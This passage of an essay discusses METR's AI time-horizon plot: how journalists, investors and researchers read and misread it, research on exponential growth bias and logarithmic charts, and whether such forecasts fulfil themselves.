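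Steinhardt acknowledges that carbon dioxide was an easier choice of measure, because scientists understood how emissions cause warming. No comparable theory links an AI model's time horizon to harm. Fithian and Nguyen add that the Keeling curve records a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that researchers can dispute and improve. METR also has to replace its tasks as models master them, whereas scientists measure the same quantity in air samples from 1960 and 2026. Even an undisputed measurement doesn't guarantee a response, since carbon dioxide has kept rising for as long as scientists have recorded it at Mauna Loa.

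### Waiting for the next point

By early 2026, each new time horizon drew wide attention when it was released. In February, an MIT Technology Review explainer called METR's plot "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR researchers told the magazine that people drop the caveats when they share the plot. The researchers still expected the trend to hold.

In April, Kevin Roose of the New York Times profiled METR in an article that also ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. He called the plot a "discourse-dominating obsession" among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, who searched it for signs that progress was speeding up or tapering off. Roose also described how people picked the METR result they liked. Sceptics cited a randomised trial published in 2025 as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, while optimists and people worried about catastrophe cited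 the time horizons. Software developers in the trial estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. METR later estimated that AI tools probably made developers about 20% faster.

METR's researchers know the plot and its flaws better than almost anyone, but Roose reports that their estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion starting in 2026 ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

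METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, drew a lot of attention for a single uncertain point. A reader of the newsletter *AI 157* took it as a sign that AI was advancing faster than people had expected. Another replied that people were changing their views too much over a measurement that METR's own staff had called noisy. METR soon lowered its estimate to about 12 hours. AI Digest, a popular explainer last updated that March, opens with the claim that agents can do coding tasks that take humans "over fourteen hours", and introduces the 50% success rate further down.

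The public mood has often moved independently of the plots. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in August 2025 but that the public saw it as a flop. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of other programmers also changed their minds after using Opus 4.5, although METR's plot had shown rapid progress all year.

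### How people read exponential growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria described the pattern with a formula in 1975. If a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ per period, its true value after t periods is κ(1 + ρ)^t, but people answer as if it were

b(t) = α × κ × (1 + ρ)^(βt)

where β is between 0 and 1 and α is at least 1. Someone with β = 0.5 and α = 1 expects the square root of the true growth, so they turn a thousandfold increase into a 32-fold one. The effect is therefore small for short forecasts and enormous for long ones.

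The wording of the question matters a great deal. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report an experiment from March 2020 with 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities in fields other than science and mathematics. The students had to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. Half of them received a daily growth rate, and the others received the equivalent doubling time. These were the median answers:

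| Growth | Correct answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

With α = 1 in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, the median answers for fast growth give a β of about 0.4 for students told the growth rate and 0.8 for those told the doubling time. METR and the journalists who cover it mostly use doubling times, the wording that misleads people less. But doubling times can also make people guess too high, since the median answer from students told the doubling time for slow growth was about 15% above the correct one.

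The students showed the bias even though they knew about it. More than 80% in each group believed that most other participants had guessed too low. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, cites evidence that even people with advanced training in mathematics make this mistake.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid if it reduced growth from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer was about 985,000, and most students guessed far too low with either wording. Readers of METR's plot face the same difficulty when they compare possible slopes. Doubling every four months sounds less than twice as fast as doubling every seven, but over five years it produces almost 90 times as much growth.

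People who assume that exponential growth is linear can overestimate as well as underestimate. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. As they reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Someone who remembers AI progress this way will overestimate how good earlier models were and underestimate how good recent ones are.

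A logarithmic scale helps people forecast exponential growth because it shows steady growth as a straight line, which they can extend. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Each person saw every epidemic on linear and logarithmic scales, with the vertical axis ending at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. With a logarithmic scale, estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, but too low for faster ones. The worst underestimates came from linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, on which the early growth looked almost flat.

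The researchers had explained logarithmic scales to these volunteers first, which gave them an advantage over most people who see a trend plot. Readers without that training do worse. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues found that 84% of Americans who saw COVID-19 deaths on a linear chart correctly answered a basic question about it, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. The epidemics in Hutzler's study also slowed as they spread, so extending the logarithmic chart in a straight line would have given too high an answer. Some accurate answers may have come from making this error and another that cancelled it out.

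A logarithmic scale also makes uncertainty look smaller. After METR's correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On METR's logarithmic plot, that interval takes up a quarter of the height between GPT-2's 2 seconds and the 12-hour estimate. On a linear axis, it would be five times as tall as the estimate. A reader who sees a neat line of dots can easily miss that the newest one is compatible with both less than a day's work and more than a week's.

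*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that Lammers and colleagues found that simple step-by-step calculations reduced people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth and increased their support for social distancing. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI trend plots, so the plots' effect on the public's policy preferences is unknown.

### Forecasts that help bring themselves about

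Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that people kept going partly because they expected it to continue. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes Moore, who in 2000 called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". He explained that companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests". Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

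A shared expectation was especially useful in the chip industry because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needed new lithography machines, materials and design software to be ready at the same time, and their makers had to start work years earlier. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry had to achieve and when. A supplier that trusted the roadmap could invest before it had a customer. Sociologists of technology such as Harro van Lente have studied how such promises turn into requirements. Once enough people have planned around a promised advance, failing to deliver it becomes damaging.

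The essay argues that METR's plot works the same way, "both predicting and causing" the rise in AI capabilities. But the plot didn't cause the trend it first described because, as a commenter on the essay points out, every model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before METR published it. The faster growth since 2024 also began before then, so the plot could only have influenced later progress.

The commenter also argues that AI progress follows scaling laws, which don't depend on anyone's will and so are more like physics than like Moore's law. This is less convincing, because scaling laws don't predict when progress will happen. Companies decide how much to spend on chips based on what they expect AI to be able to do, and a trend plot could affect those expectations.

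### What AI plots have changed

There is little evidence that METR's plot steers AI companies. Roose writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and the essay's author thinks that companies' efforts to raise their scores are a significant driver of short-term progress. Neither cites an internal target or an employee who describes one. There is better evidence that other public measures influence companies. Steinhardt notes that they compete for the top positions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and feature their rankings in official announcements. Companies probably take METR's plot into account too, but they would want agents that can do longer programming tasks even without it, because customers pay for such agents.

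The plot's effect on investment is mostly conjecture. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked in November 2025 that the plot had become "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". Roose thought this might be only a slight exaggeration. According to the essay, the plot probably increased venture funding because Sequoia endorsed it and venture capitalists tend to follow one another. Fithian and Nguyen write that it has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns.

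The Sequoia article shows that investors used the plot to argue for investment, but not that they invested more because of it. They had other reasons to be optimistic. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised rate of 700% over six months, and that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December. Separating the plot's effect from these other reasons would require evidence such as investment committees' records, or a consistent movement in share prices when METR adds a point.

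The plot's influence on other researchers is much easier to document. The AI Futures Project built it into its forecasts, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has produced a version for cybersecurity. METR has also used the trend in safety assessments. According to the same commenter, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1 found that further development would pose low risk if trends held, based on "an aggressive extrapolation of our time horizon metric" over six months. Assuming a steep trend is cautious here, because a model that would still be too weak to cause a catastrophe after six months of unusually fast progress would also be too weak after slower progress.

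A forecast can also prompt actions that help prevent it from coming true. If Congress adopted Sanders's ban on new data centres, growth in computing power would slow, and time horizons would probably grow more slowly too. The plot would then look like a failed forecast even though it had helped persuade people to support the ban.

### How researchers respond

METR has responded to misreadings mainly by publishing more about the plot's limits, including confidence intervals, notes on what time horizons don't measure, research on how much they depend on the scaffold, and a correction of its own modelling error. Others attach warnings to their plots. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* fits an exponential to its cybersecurity results but calls the curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". In November 2025 the institute estimated that 80% horizons in cybersecurity were doubling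 every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises growth over a year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the steeper trend predicted.

Some writers still extrapolate but state each assumption. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line to the frontier models released before the era of coding agents and another to more recent progress. The two lines project that agents will reach 80% success on month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, and on year-long tasks between January 2030 and August 2032. The paper warns that these dates don't establish when agents could reliably build and maintain a complete software product. It also projected, using data that ended with models from April, that agents would reach 50% success on week-long tasks around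 December 2026, and they reportedly did so by November.

Others try to correct how people use the plot. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 objects to using just 14 tasks to draw conclusions about AGI timelines, US-China competition, research priorities or the quality of individual models. Wiblin admits that in past podcast episodes he treated the plot as evidence that AI would soon take over AI research. He now stresses that programming is only part of that research, and that programming's share shrinks as AI automates it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point. This keeps them from overreacting to one noisy measurement, but they still have to choose which years to use for the slope.

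Many researchers assume that an exponential trend will continue unless they have a reason to think otherwise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) starts from continued exponential improvement, most visible on METR's plot, and says there may be a recent upward bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that the curve is about to flatten. But nobody applies this default to every trend. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had in early 2026, it would equal current world GDP in early 2028. He presents this as a naive extrapolation and cautions that the growth rates are averages over very short periods. People extend a trend when they find the result believable, so their prior beliefs affect the forecast even when they think they are only following the data.

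Witkin rejects the plot altogether. He sees its "memetic energy" as a worrying sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it lends rigour to a story they already accept. But sound research also spreads faster when people like its conclusion, so the plot's popularity is not evidence against it.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* accepts METR's measurements but doubts that publishing them reduces the danger from AI. The essay argues that AI companies and investors can act on METR's plot more easily than the public can, and that the most widely read coverage of the plot didn't emphasise safety more than other writing about AI. It favours evaluations that imply what companies should do, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. It concedes that governments may benefit from the plot, a purpose that METR's head, Beth Barnes, had in mind. In *The most important graph in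 AI right now*, a 2025 interview, she said she wanted to dispel the idea that experts had the situation under control and would warn everyone in time.

### Empiricists and extrapolators

Samuel Hammond's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) offers a psychological explanation for the disagreement. The title contrasts people who wait for evidence of AI's effects with people who extend the trend. Hammond calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness" and compares AI to a tsunami. In his comparison, the sea had drawn back from the shore when ChatGPT appeared, and most people on the beach carried on as before. By 2026 most had left, but many still ignored the official forecasts and believed they could ride out the wave in a high-rise.

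Hammond's main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted an S-curve to METR's data. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day it appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time", as he puts it. METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 came about two weeks later, but it did contradict the paper's curve. Still, blindness to exponential growth is a poor explanation for the error. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve rather than relying on intuition, and it failed largely because they fitted it to raw hours.

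A sceptic can also accept every point on METR's plot and still reject Hammond's conclusion. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that METR employees describe the plot carefully, while others use it as evidence that AI's general capabilities are improving exponentially. It similarly argues that revenue could be growing because of an investment bubble or because AI is useful for a limited range of work. On this view, the extrapolators have correctly extended a trend in software tasks but drawn a much broader conclusion from it.

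Hammond's side has the better record on the trend, since people who expected it to stop in 2025 or early 2026 were wrong. But the research on exponential growth bias can't show how long the trend will last. Schonger and Sele told their students that cases would keep doubling every three days and tested whether they could calculate the result. Forecasters of AI have to judge whether the doubling will continue, and they can get that wrong even if their arithmetic is perfect.
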